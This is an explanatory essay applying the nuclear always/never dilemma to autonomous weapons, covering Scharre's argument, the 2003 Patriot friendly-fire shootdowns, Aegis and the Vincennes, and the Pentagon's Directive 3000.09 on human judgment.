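# The always/never dilemma applied to autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

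## The nuclear dilemma and Scharre's comparison with autonomous weapons

The always/never dilemma is a problem in the command of nuclear weapons. A state wants these weapons to work every time the proper authority orders their use and never to go off otherwise, whether by accident or because an officer acted alone. Steps that help with one aim tend to hurt the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver described the problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over the American arsenal, and writers on nuclear command still use the phrase.

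Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. In *Army of None* (2018), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that such weapons raise a problem analogous to the nuclear dilemma: they must strike the enemy but must not strike friendly forces or civilians. The comparison is relevant to policy. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over such weapons, and many states want international law to require "meaningful human control". Both standards depend on how much a commander may decide in advance and what a person must still decide at the time.

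### Always, never and civilian control

*Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) summarises Feaver's dilemma as the requirement that nuclear weapons "should always launch when ordered, but never without proper authorisation." Specialists call measures that make sure a weapon is available when ordered positive control, and measures that prevent any other use negative control. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019; NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications) links the balance between the two to what happens when a nuclear force loses contact with the leadership. A force that leans towards negative control fails safe, meaning that nothing launches, while one that leans towards positive control fails deadly, meaning that the officers holding the weapons can still use them.

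The conflict between "always" and "never" also affects warhead design. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, modern American warheads contain a part called a weaklink. The warhead cannot detonate without it, and its designers built it to fail early in a fire or crash, which makes the bomb inert. The weaklink makes an accidental detonation a little less likely, but it could in principle also prevent an intended one. The department requires that, in normal conditions and before anyone has sent the arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.

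In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers (2017) describe always, never and civilian control as a trilemma. Political leaders wanted civilian control to be far tighter over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. This is a separate demand, because a military that handled the weapons flawlessly could satisfy always and never but still fail it if its own generals held the legal authority to launch.

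### Coded locks and pre-delegation

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon until the right combination is entered. President Kennedy ordered such locks for all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, both American and allied, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962). In advice attached to the memorandum, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, considered several dangers: a psychotic individual, troops using the weapons without authority in a tense moment, and an organised group seizing them. He thought the available hardware would probably deal with the first and would deter the second, but could not fully protect against the third.

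Wiesner also saw that the lock could undermine "always", because the weapon would not work if the combination failed to arrive from a higher headquarters. He did not expect the lock to make the weapon itself less reliable, but the readiness of the force now depended on its communications. As a remedy, he suggested that headquarters could release the combination to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the earlier readiness but also the earlier level of control. The same lock can therefore favor always or never to almost any degree, depending on who has the combination and when they get it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who put readiness first, held that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

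Pre-delegation, in which a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to use weapons under stated conditions, has the opposite effect. Dwight Eisenhower approved such instructions in 1957 and wrote parts of them himself. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. One plan, in force until at least 1968, provided for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if the president had died or could not be found.

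If launch authority is delegated in advance, an enemy gains little by killing the president or cutting the wires, because the orders are already in the field. Delegation also costs almost nothing, while communications that could survive every worst case would be ruinously expensive. But "never" and civilian control then depend on the integrity of the commander, who must hold everything that goes into a valid launch order and could make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down. A lock whose code must come from Washington would defeat the purpose, since the arrangement exists for the moment when no code can arrive.

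Writing the instructions is also hard, because someone has to decide how far down the chain of command the authority goes and how much latitude it carries, for scenarios that planners can only dimly imagine. Feaver and Geers find the case for delegating authority strongest for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped air defence missiles, which are useful only for a short time and would explode mostly in American and Canadian airspace. Even with these weapons, Eisenhower worried about allies whose territory lay under the blast.

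Every nuclear state has to delegate at some point, because someone junior eventually has to deliver the weapon. Narang and Arceneaux both conclude that the useful question is when a state delegates, whether in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in a war. The earlier it delegates, the longer it faces the risk of accidental or unauthorised use.

### Why Sagan expected accidents

Normal accident theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that even a well-run organisation cannot prevent serious accidents forever if a dangerous technology is both complex and tightly coupled. Such accidents may be rare, but over a long enough time they are inevitable. Complexity means that the system's parts interact in ways no designer foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

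In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) retells Perrow's textbook case, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, and two cooling pumps shut off. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator failed. All of this took thirteen seconds, but the operators needed two hours and twenty minutes to discover the stuck valve.

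High-reliability theory is based on organisations that run complicated machinery and seldom have accidents, such as the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. According to Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), its proponents credit a habit of deferring to expertise and learning from failures, and a structure that lets authority move up or down as the situation requires. Some scholars have proposed the model for managing autonomous weapons. Ding objects that both theories take too narrow a view of software-heavy military systems, whose flaws may originate in procurement or software development, long before any crew uses the equipment.

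The American nuclear arsenal seemed to support high-reliability theory, since no weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, began his research expecting the theory to explain that record. But he found a long series of close calls in the files, and in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he sided with Perrow, reluctantly by his own account. In one of the best-known false alarms, a training tape left in a warning computer in 1979 led American officers to believe at first that a Soviet attack had begun. Sagan blamed political leaders' demands rather than incompetence. He wrote that the military had "been asked to do the impossible," because its forces had to be able to destroy a huge range of targets at a moment's notice, every day of the year, and never have a serious accident. He credited Feaver with the name for this pair of demands.

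The absence of an accidental nuclear detonation is still evidence that the military could handle these weapons safely, and Sagan granted that it did better than anyone should reasonably have expected. But a modest accident rate and some luck could also produce a few decades without a detonation, and the close calls are hard to reconcile with the view that the military had solved the problem.

### Scharre's argument

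In the tenth chapter of *Army of None*, Scharre describes near misses in nuclear operations and uses Sagan's work to explain them. Sagan argues that militaries must serve demands other than safety, and that meeting both demands of the always/never dilemma is effectively impossible. Scharre says autonomous weapons have "an analogous problem to the always/never dilemma". Once in operation, they have to find and destroy enemy targets without hitting friendly forces or civilian objects. He adds that people might tolerate some isolated mistakes with autonomous weapons, unlike with nuclear weapons, but not gross errors.

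Scharre's comparison takes up only two sentences of a long chapter. He argues that if militaries cannot dependably keep track of their nuclear weapons, there is even less reason to expect them to manage it with autonomous ones. Autonomous weapons could spread to many countries, some of them less concerned about safety. They also look less dangerous than nuclear weapons, and a belief that automation improves safety could make militaries less careful with them than with other conventional arms.

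Scharre doubts that the methods of high-reliability organisations would close the gap. Those organisations learn from daily practice in their real operating conditions, whereas militaries spend most of their days at peace. High-reliability organisations also work in surroundings that are not hostile to safety, whereas an enemy who finds a flaw in an autonomous system can exploit it until a human notices. Finally, these organisations are reliable because their people bend procedures when events depart from the plan. People design, test and switch on a fully autonomous weapon, but they are absent while it operates.

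Human involvement depends on the weapon's degree of autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human has selected or authorised (often called "human in the loop"). A supervised autonomous weapon engages on its own while a human watches and can stop it ("on the loop"). With full autonomy, a human can neither authorise an engagement nor stop it in time. In 2016, Scharre linked these degrees of autonomy to risk through what he called a weapon's damage potential, which depends on how hazardous its task and surroundings are and how long it can keep failing before someone corrects it. Semi-autonomous operation keeps that interval short because the machine stops for approval after each step. A fully autonomous weapon could, in the worst case, keep engaging the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

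This argument rests mainly on normal accident theory. Complexity, tight coupling and the absence of a human would make autonomous weapons prone to accidents even without the always/never dilemma. The dilemma explains why a military cannot simply make the weapons more cautious. A weapon that holds its fire whenever there is doubt will also let real attackers through.

### Obedience and identification

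In the nuclear case, the "never" failure is a weapon going off without authorization. Coded locks are possible because the president either gave the order or did not, and engineers can represent that answer as a string of digits. The hard problem for an autonomous weapon usually comes later, after a commander has properly ordered the attack and switched the weapon on. The weapon must then distinguish an enemy vehicle from a farmer's truck, and headquarters cannot transmit a code that makes this distinction. A military could fit coded locks to its autonomous weapons, and probably should, but they would protect against thieves and rogue officers without preventing the weapon from misidentifying a target.

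The two kinds of failure can overlap. An autonomous weapon that keeps firing after its operators have ordered it to stop has failed in a way similar to a nuclear weapon used without authorization. But the failure Scharre describes, hitting friends or civilians while looking for the enemy, is mostly a matter of misidentifying targets when the weapon is already authorized to attack.

Pre-delegation is the closest nuclear parallel to autonomous weapons. Commanders use both when an attack may come too fast for consultation or when they expect to lose communications. In both, a senior person writes down conditions in advance, which raises the questions of how specific those conditions should be and how authority returns to the top. Defensive uses are also preferred in both cases. The American Patriot and Aegis systems, which can fire automatically, exist mainly to shoot down incoming missiles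 and aircraft. *Meaningful human command* (2023) develops a very similar approach to pre-delegation for autonomous weapons, called advance control directives, which commanders would write before deployment. It argues that command can keep humans responsible without constant direct control.

An officer with pre-delegated nuclear launch authority can still assess the situation when it arises and decline to fire. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a 1983 case that shows the value of such human judgment, although the officer involved, Stanislav Petrov, was a watch officer with no launch authority. A Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles with the highest confidence. Petrov had "a funny feeling in my gut", put the odds of a real attack at even, and reported a malfunction. An autonomous weapon removes that human check, but it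 also removes the risk that a human delegate will exceed his instructions. General Curtis LeMay, who ran America's nuclear bombers, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would strike first if he saw the Russians massing their planes. Software has no ambition or fear that could lead it to exceed its instructions, but it will follow them even in situations its designers did not foresee.

Nuclear and autonomous weapons also differ in how often they are used, how many owners they have and how much harm they can do. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the "always" side has gone untested and a tiny accident rate is a sensible goal. Conventional weapons are fired often, so even a small error rate regularly produces victims, but each firing also gives the user some evidence about how the weapon behaves. More owners means more safety cultures, and the worst of them may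 determine the accident rate. One wrong shot from an autonomous weapon does far less harm than a nuclear detonation, so Scharre can say that some isolated mistakes might be tolerable.

Scharre's tolerance for accidents makes sense if they are isolated, but his own earlier paper gives grounds for doubting that they would be. People in the same situation err in different ways, so thousands of soldiers will almost never make the same mistake at once, whereas weapons that share a design share its flaws. If one copy misidentifies a certain kind of vehicle, every copy may, and the result could be fratricide, the killing of one's own side, across a whole front.

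### How far the dilemma stretches

Feaver himself was wary of extending the idea. Writing about cyber weapons, Feaver and Geers noted that soldiers and officials would face familiar pressures of speed and surprise, and might have to automate the authority to respond, not just delegate it. They still concluded that cyber attacks do not pose the always/never dilemma, because such attacks do not threaten a society's existence. The United States tolerates low-level cyber attacks every day. With less at stake, political leaders have less reason to accept the risks of pre-delegation. Feaver and Geers added that a defender often cannot tell who is attacking, which weakens the case for authorising retaliation in advance.

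Most autonomous weapons would not meet that standard either. Missing a drone or wrongly striking a truck is grave, but it would not destroy a country. The uncertainty about attackers also has a counterpart in the uncertainty about targets.

Few writers seem to have taken up Scharre's comparison for conventional weapons. Most work that combines the dilemma with automation is about nuclear forces. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, use an always/never requirement to identify which nuclear computer systems need protection. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) draws on Feaver to study automated nuclear launch. A year after his book, Scharre, writing with Horowitz and colleagues, applied the term to nuclear operations as one example of the balance every military strikes between safety and effectiveness. That milder description may suit autonomous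 weapons better than the always/never label.

### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation shows what that balance involves. The figures are invented. Suppose a weapon's sensors pick up an object, and let $p$ be the probability that it is hostile. A wrong shot costs $F$, and a missed threat costs $M$. Firing has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and holding fire has an expected cost of $pM$. Firing is worthwhile when the second is larger, which works out as

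$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

For a warship under missile attack in empty water, with $F=1$ and $M=10$, the threshold is 1/11, so it makes sense to fire at anything with more than about a 9% chance of being a missile. For a slow aircraft near a civilian air route, which might be an airliner and could do little damage if hostile, $F=1{,}000$ and $M=1$ give a threshold of 99.9%.

A person who can see the situation can switch between these thresholds in a moment, but an autonomous weapon's threshold is fixed before anyone has seen the situation. If the crew set it to 9% for the missile attack and the weapon then encounters the slow aircraft, with even odds that it is hostile, the weapon will fire, at an expected loss of 500 instead of 0.5 for holding fire. If the crew instead set it to 99.9% and the weapon faces the missile attack, it will hold fire against an object with a 90% chance of being a missile,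 at an expected loss of 9 instead of 0.1 for firing.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, but nuclear weapons stand apart because both costs are so large. If $F$ and $M$ are both 1, or both a million, the threshold is 50%. At even odds, the best available choice has an expected cost of half a unit in the first case and half a million units in the second. No threshold setting removes this expected cost, which is roughly what Sagan meant by asking for the impossible. Only better information reduces it, and that helps with always and never together.

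Designers could let the threshold vary with the setting. They would then have to decide beforehand how bad each type of error would be in each setting, and rely on the machine to recognise which setting it was in. Designers must also trust the probability the machine reports. Avin and Amadae point out that an adversary can craft inputs that reliably make a trained model misclassify sensor data, and a threshold of 99.9% gives no protection if the adversary can push the reported probability above it.

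## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three friendly airmen. Both times the system had reported an enemy missile where there was none. In the same weeks, Patriot batteries engaged every Iraqi ballistic missile that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles hurt anyone. The campaign is therefore a rare wartime record of how a highly automated weapon performed when it had to both strike the enemy and spare its own side.

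### How Patriot classifies and fires

A Patriot battery's computer turns radar reflections into tracks and classifies each one as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on a radar's emissions). It relies heavily on the flight path. A ballistic missile follows an arc that looks nothing like level flight, but an anti-radiation missile descends towards the radar much as an aircraft descends to land. The battery also sends out an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The lack of an answer counts towards a hostile classification.

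In manual, or semi-automatic, mode, the system cannot fire until an operator approves the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. Crews can choose a different mode for each kind of threat, and in either mode they can abort a missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s against nuclear missiles. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot late in that decade, heard about the link from one of the contractor's engineers. Once a human gave Safeguard the go-ahead, its computer ran most of the battle. That was reasonable for the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot would matter far less than a warhead that got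 through. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, where mistakes are more likely and matter more.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Later upgrades let the system engage short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a human to take part in every step, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley recalls reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army was still confident in the system afterward, and then cut both the training and the experience level of its crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence, and after the 2003 shootdowns one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything.

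### The Tornado

The battery that shot down the Tornado was working almost alone. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, the battery's communications suite had not yet arrived from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Scharre adds that the crew had trained on different equipment, and that an attack on a nearby base that night had drawn soldiers away to guard the perimeter. Three people remained in the command trailer, under a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

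At 2.48 a.m. local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq and had begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Its path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide and not just the known Iraqi threat. The battery sent an IFF query and received no answer, and the screen showed a missile coming straight at the crew.

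The lieutenant asked other units by radio whether they could see the track. None could, but their radars may have been in the wrong place. Shooting at anti-radiation missiles was not the battery's main job, though its rules allowed it to fire in self-defence. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and Dave Williams. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft's path changed.

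Scharre leaves open whether the airmen had switched off their IFF. He also calls the safeguard "doubly broken", since the battery had not loaded the codes it needed to recognise the aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence, the board ruled out a switching error and thought a power failure most likely, possibly one that the cockpit did not display. The Ministry also says that the battery lacked codes only for Mode 1, the unencrypted form of IFF. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form, worked throughout, so a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement.

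Some of this was avoidable. Operational testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army had not fixed the fault or taught operators about it.

### The F/A-18

The next day an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery and knocked out its radar, without hurting the crew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that a Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter before it fired.

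Commanders now ordered batteries to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could still track targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile therefore took two human acts, readying the launcher and approving the target. Batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so they could fire at those once someone had readied a launcher.

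On 2 April the batteries supporting the advance on Baghdad stood in a line along the highway instead of in their usual wide pattern, and their radars probably interfered with one another. The screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer overseeing the engagement from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles or forgot it under pressure.

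As soon as a launcher became ready, the system fired two missiles. They flew to where the ground radar had placed the target, switched on their own seekers and found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 nearby. White's IFF was working, and the Patriot radar had correctly shown his jet as an aircraft. He reported the missiles over the radio and tried to evade them, but both hit.

Standby was a "never" measure that gave commanders a second look before a shot, and automatic mode was an "always" setting that saved seconds against a fast missile. Each was sensible on its own, but together they turned an order that sounded like preparation into the decision to fire. Had the launchers already been at ready, the false track would have set off a launch without any human act. Standby gave the director a chance to prevent the shot, but he did not realise it.

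Using manual mode against ballistic missiles as well would have closed the gap, but it would have slowed the response to a real attack. A plain warning on the director's screen that a track already met the firing criteria would have had almost no drawback. So the conflict between always and never explains only part of this accident, and poor design and training explain the rest.

### Two fratricides or three

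Scharre counts nine successful engagements and three fratricides, so fratricides make up 25% of the total. His third fratricide is the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot was the target and did not fire. Hawley counts two fratricides in eleven engagements, or 18%. He describes all eleven as engagements of ballistic missiles, although the Tornado's track was classified as an anti-radiation missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also lists three fratricides, but it counts eight of the nine engagements as certain successes and one as probable.

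Hawley's figure is the better measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target. It implies that nine of the eleven tracks were hostile. If the crews could not tell hostile tracks from friendly ones, firing at all eleven was worthwhile only if destroying a friendly aircraft was less than four and a half times as bad as letting a missile through.

The risk to any one flight was far smaller. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. But there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile. If the computers had mistaken just one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, there would have been about as many false missiles as real ones. The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust its software, was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war.

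### Blame and automation bias

Scharre writes that investigators found nobody at fault in either shootdown. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) confirms this for the Tornado, reporting that US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined no one.

Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, on the grounds that he had enough evidence to abort the missiles after launch. He does not say whether the director received it. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators had found violations of standard launch procedures, but the public summary did not describe them. According to press coverage in the AI Incident Database,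 Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings because its commander had asked for a review of them.

Army researchers diagnosed automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept what a machine reports without questioning it enough. Scharre agrees, and compares the Patriot crews unfavourably with Stanislav Petrov, who doubted his warning system in 1983. The comparison is harsh on the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Petrov had good reason for doubt, because a real American first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. The Patriot lieutenant also asked for confirmation, but she learned little from the answers, and waiting could have killed her crew. Scharre himself writes that nothing suggested a friendly aircraft. The uncritical trust came earlier, from trainers who taught crews to react quickly, engage early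 and believe the system. Automation bias only partly explains the F/A-18 shootdown, because the director's main error was to misunderstand what his order would do.

Hawley concludes from his 35 years with Patriot that people are very bad at supervising automation. They must stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens and then immediately understand a strange situation. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the rules require human control. In his experience, developers considered such rules met if there was "a warm body" at the console. He still wants automatic modes for mass missile attacks, which could overwhelm operators who distrusted the machine too much.

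### Patriot after 2003

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Every shot now needed specific approval from the Air Force, and a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for that. The order protected friendly aircraft by largely giving up the "always" side of the dilemma. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so the order never caused a missed interception. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

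The Army also added checks on engagement decisions and taught operators to query the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

Patriot has been suspected of friendly fire at least twice since. DefenseMirror reported in August 2024 that Ukraine was investigating whether one of its Patriots had shot down its own F-16. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", and many observers suspected a Patriot. Later press accounts, collected in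 Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible instead. If these accounts are right, a human pilot shot down more friendly aircraft in one incident than Patriot did in the entire 2003 war.

### Aegis and the Vincennes

Scharre contrasts Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's system for linking a warship's radar to its weapons. Patriot's designers wrote its firing rules years before the war. On an Aegis ship, officers and senior sailors begin drafting the rules months before a deployment, for the threats they expect in that region, and the captain approves them. Only the captain can activate them, or delegate that power in writing to the officer on watch. The rules can apply different settings to different threats:

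| Setting | What the computer does | What a human must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects | Carry out the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action before firing |
| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet the rules | Nothing, but can intervene |

A hardware cutout, the Fire Inhibit Switch, also prevents any weapon from firing until an officer turns its key. When a ship arrives in a new region, the crew runs the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether anything there would make the system fire.

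At the Navy's training centre, Scharre watched a simulated manual engagement take less than a minute. With Auto-Special active, the missiles launched within a few seconds of the officer turning the key, and the officer immediately turned it back.

This is logically the same arrangement that failed on 2 April 2003, when automatic rules were running, a separate block held back the weapons, and the system fired as soon as someone removed the block. The difference is that the Aegis crew knew what turning the key would do. Their captain had approved the rules, and the key was in the same room. In the Patriot case, the order came from battalion headquarters, while the setting that made it result in firing was in the batteries. The person in charge also differs. The captain who ran the Aegis demonstration had eighteen years' experience when he took command of his ship.

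The Navy's care comes largely from an earlier disaster. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis warship, was fighting Iranian boats when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and an Iranian F-14 took off close together from the same airport. The crew confused the two tracks. The airliner was on its normal route with its IFF transmitting, but it did not answer the ship's warnings. The captain was convinced that a fighter was approaching and ordered his crew to fire, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

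Scharre attributes the shootdown to human error and argues that more automation might have helped, because with well-written rules, Aegis should not have fired at such an aircraft. This is plausible, since the crew were overloaded and the correct information was available, whereas in the Tornado case the computer never received the reply that would have corrected it. But rules that spare anything with a civilian signal would also spare an enemy who imitated one.

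In 2018 Scharre wrote that nothing similar had happened on an Aegis ship in nearly thirty years. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea, after an attack by Houthi forces from Yemen. The crew ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that people in the ship's command centre wrongly believed that IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft were working, and that all friendly aircraft had landed. After the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

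According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. The IFF problem also affected other ships, and the Navy spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis.

### Reliability in peace and in war

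Scharre doubts that high-reliability methods would make autonomous weapons safe in war, because militaries get little practice at war, enemies exploit flaws, and nobody is present while a fully autonomous weapon operates. The Patriot and Aegis cases are relevant to all three reasons.

An Aegis crew that tests its rules with the weapons disabled learns how those rules work in peacetime. The Vincennes crew had no routine experience of a gun battle beside an airport that served both airliners and fighters. Patriot crews get even less practice. Hawley told Scharre that they train in a "sham environment", and that the Army judges commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, which discourages harder training. The Gettysburg case supports Scharre on this point, because it happened within days of the ship's return to combat.

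One reply is that war supplies the missing experience. More than 30 American surface warships took part in the recent fighting, and the Navy used what it learned to correct Aegis software. But people die when militaries learn this way, and the changes they make can go wrong. The Army changed its Patriot procedures within days of shooting down the Tornado, and the new standby procedure was part of the next accident.

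A commander wants an autonomous weapon to be predictable, but an enemy can exploit that predictability. Iraq did nothing to trick Patriot into either shootdown, so a capable opponent could probably do more harm than the 2003 record shows.

Scharre grants that a more advanced Patriot might have held its fire on ambiguous tracks, but he expects the added complexity to make its remaining failures harder to predict. The cases here somewhat weaken his point about the absence of people, because humans were present at the Tornado, F/A-18, Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns and either ordered the shot or failed to stop it. A human operator who has a minute to decide and sees wrong information on the screen may add little protection.

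People were more useful between engagements than during them. Within days of each Patriot shootdown, commanders changed how every battery could fire, and after the F/A-18 shootdown no Patriot battery fired again in that war. Commanders could not change how autonomous weapons fire while those weapons were out of contact, and every weapon with the same fault could repeat the mistake in the meantime.

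## The Pentagon's rule on human judgment: Directive 3000.09

Commanders cannot correct an autonomous weapon while it is out of contact, so most precautions have to be taken before launch. The Pentagon's rule for this is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original, according to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

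The directive sets standards for design, testing and training, and also requires senior officials to approve some weapons. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each shot. People have often misread it. A former official whose office wrote the 2023 version recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to suspect the Pentagon of stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Breaking Defense (2023) reported that he also called the revision "not a major policy change". He was broadly right, but several of the smaller changes affect the balance between always and never.

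### What the two versions require

The 2012 and 2023 versions of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* both aim to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, and the definition includes unacceptable collateral damage.

The central requirement in both versions is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators when they use force. Because the requirement includes commanders, much of this judgment can come before launch, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use the weapon.

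Weapons must go through realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon would work as anticipated, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that it will. The newer wording is weaker but more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war. Both versions require a weapon to finish an engagement within the time its commander intended or, if it can't, to stop or get an operator's input before continuing. The 2023 version adds limits on the geographic area. It also requires tests to confirm that AI software can be reprogrammed quickly, which matters when every copy of a weapon has the same flaw.

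The services must train operators and certify that they know what the system can do. Under the 2023 version, controls should also clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown did not have this information.

### Senior reviews, exemptions and the waiver

Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is in an exempt category. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the first review. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that it comes with adequate test plans and a preliminary legal review. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces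 the one for research and engineering, and the reviewers check the test results, the training and the final legal review. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires both reviews again.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, though not from the design and testing rules:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend installations or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks;
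- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, a category new in 2023;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against equipment.

The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that select equipment as targets, but that equipment can include aircraft with people inside. Patriot's automatic mode fits the exemption for defending installations, so the directive would not require senior review of a new system of the same kind.

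The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version did not let the waiver cover the legal review, but the 2023 version dropped that exception. The change may make little practical difference, because a separate clause, which the waiver does not cover, still requires each service to carry out a legal review.

It is hard to judge how well the reviews work. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for those that did.

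### Always and never in the text

The directive does not use the terms of the always/never dilemma. The following sorting of its main clauses is therefore an interpretation.

| Clause | Version | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or ask an operator if the engagement would exceed the commander's limits | Both | Never |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms select no new targets when the link fails | 2012 only | Never |
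| Two senior reviews | Both | Never |
| Exemption for defence against sudden or massed attacks | Both, wider in 2023 | Always |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Both, wider in 2023 | Always |
| Lower risk must not come from never engaging | 2023 only | Always |
| Realistic testing, training and clear controls | Both | Both |
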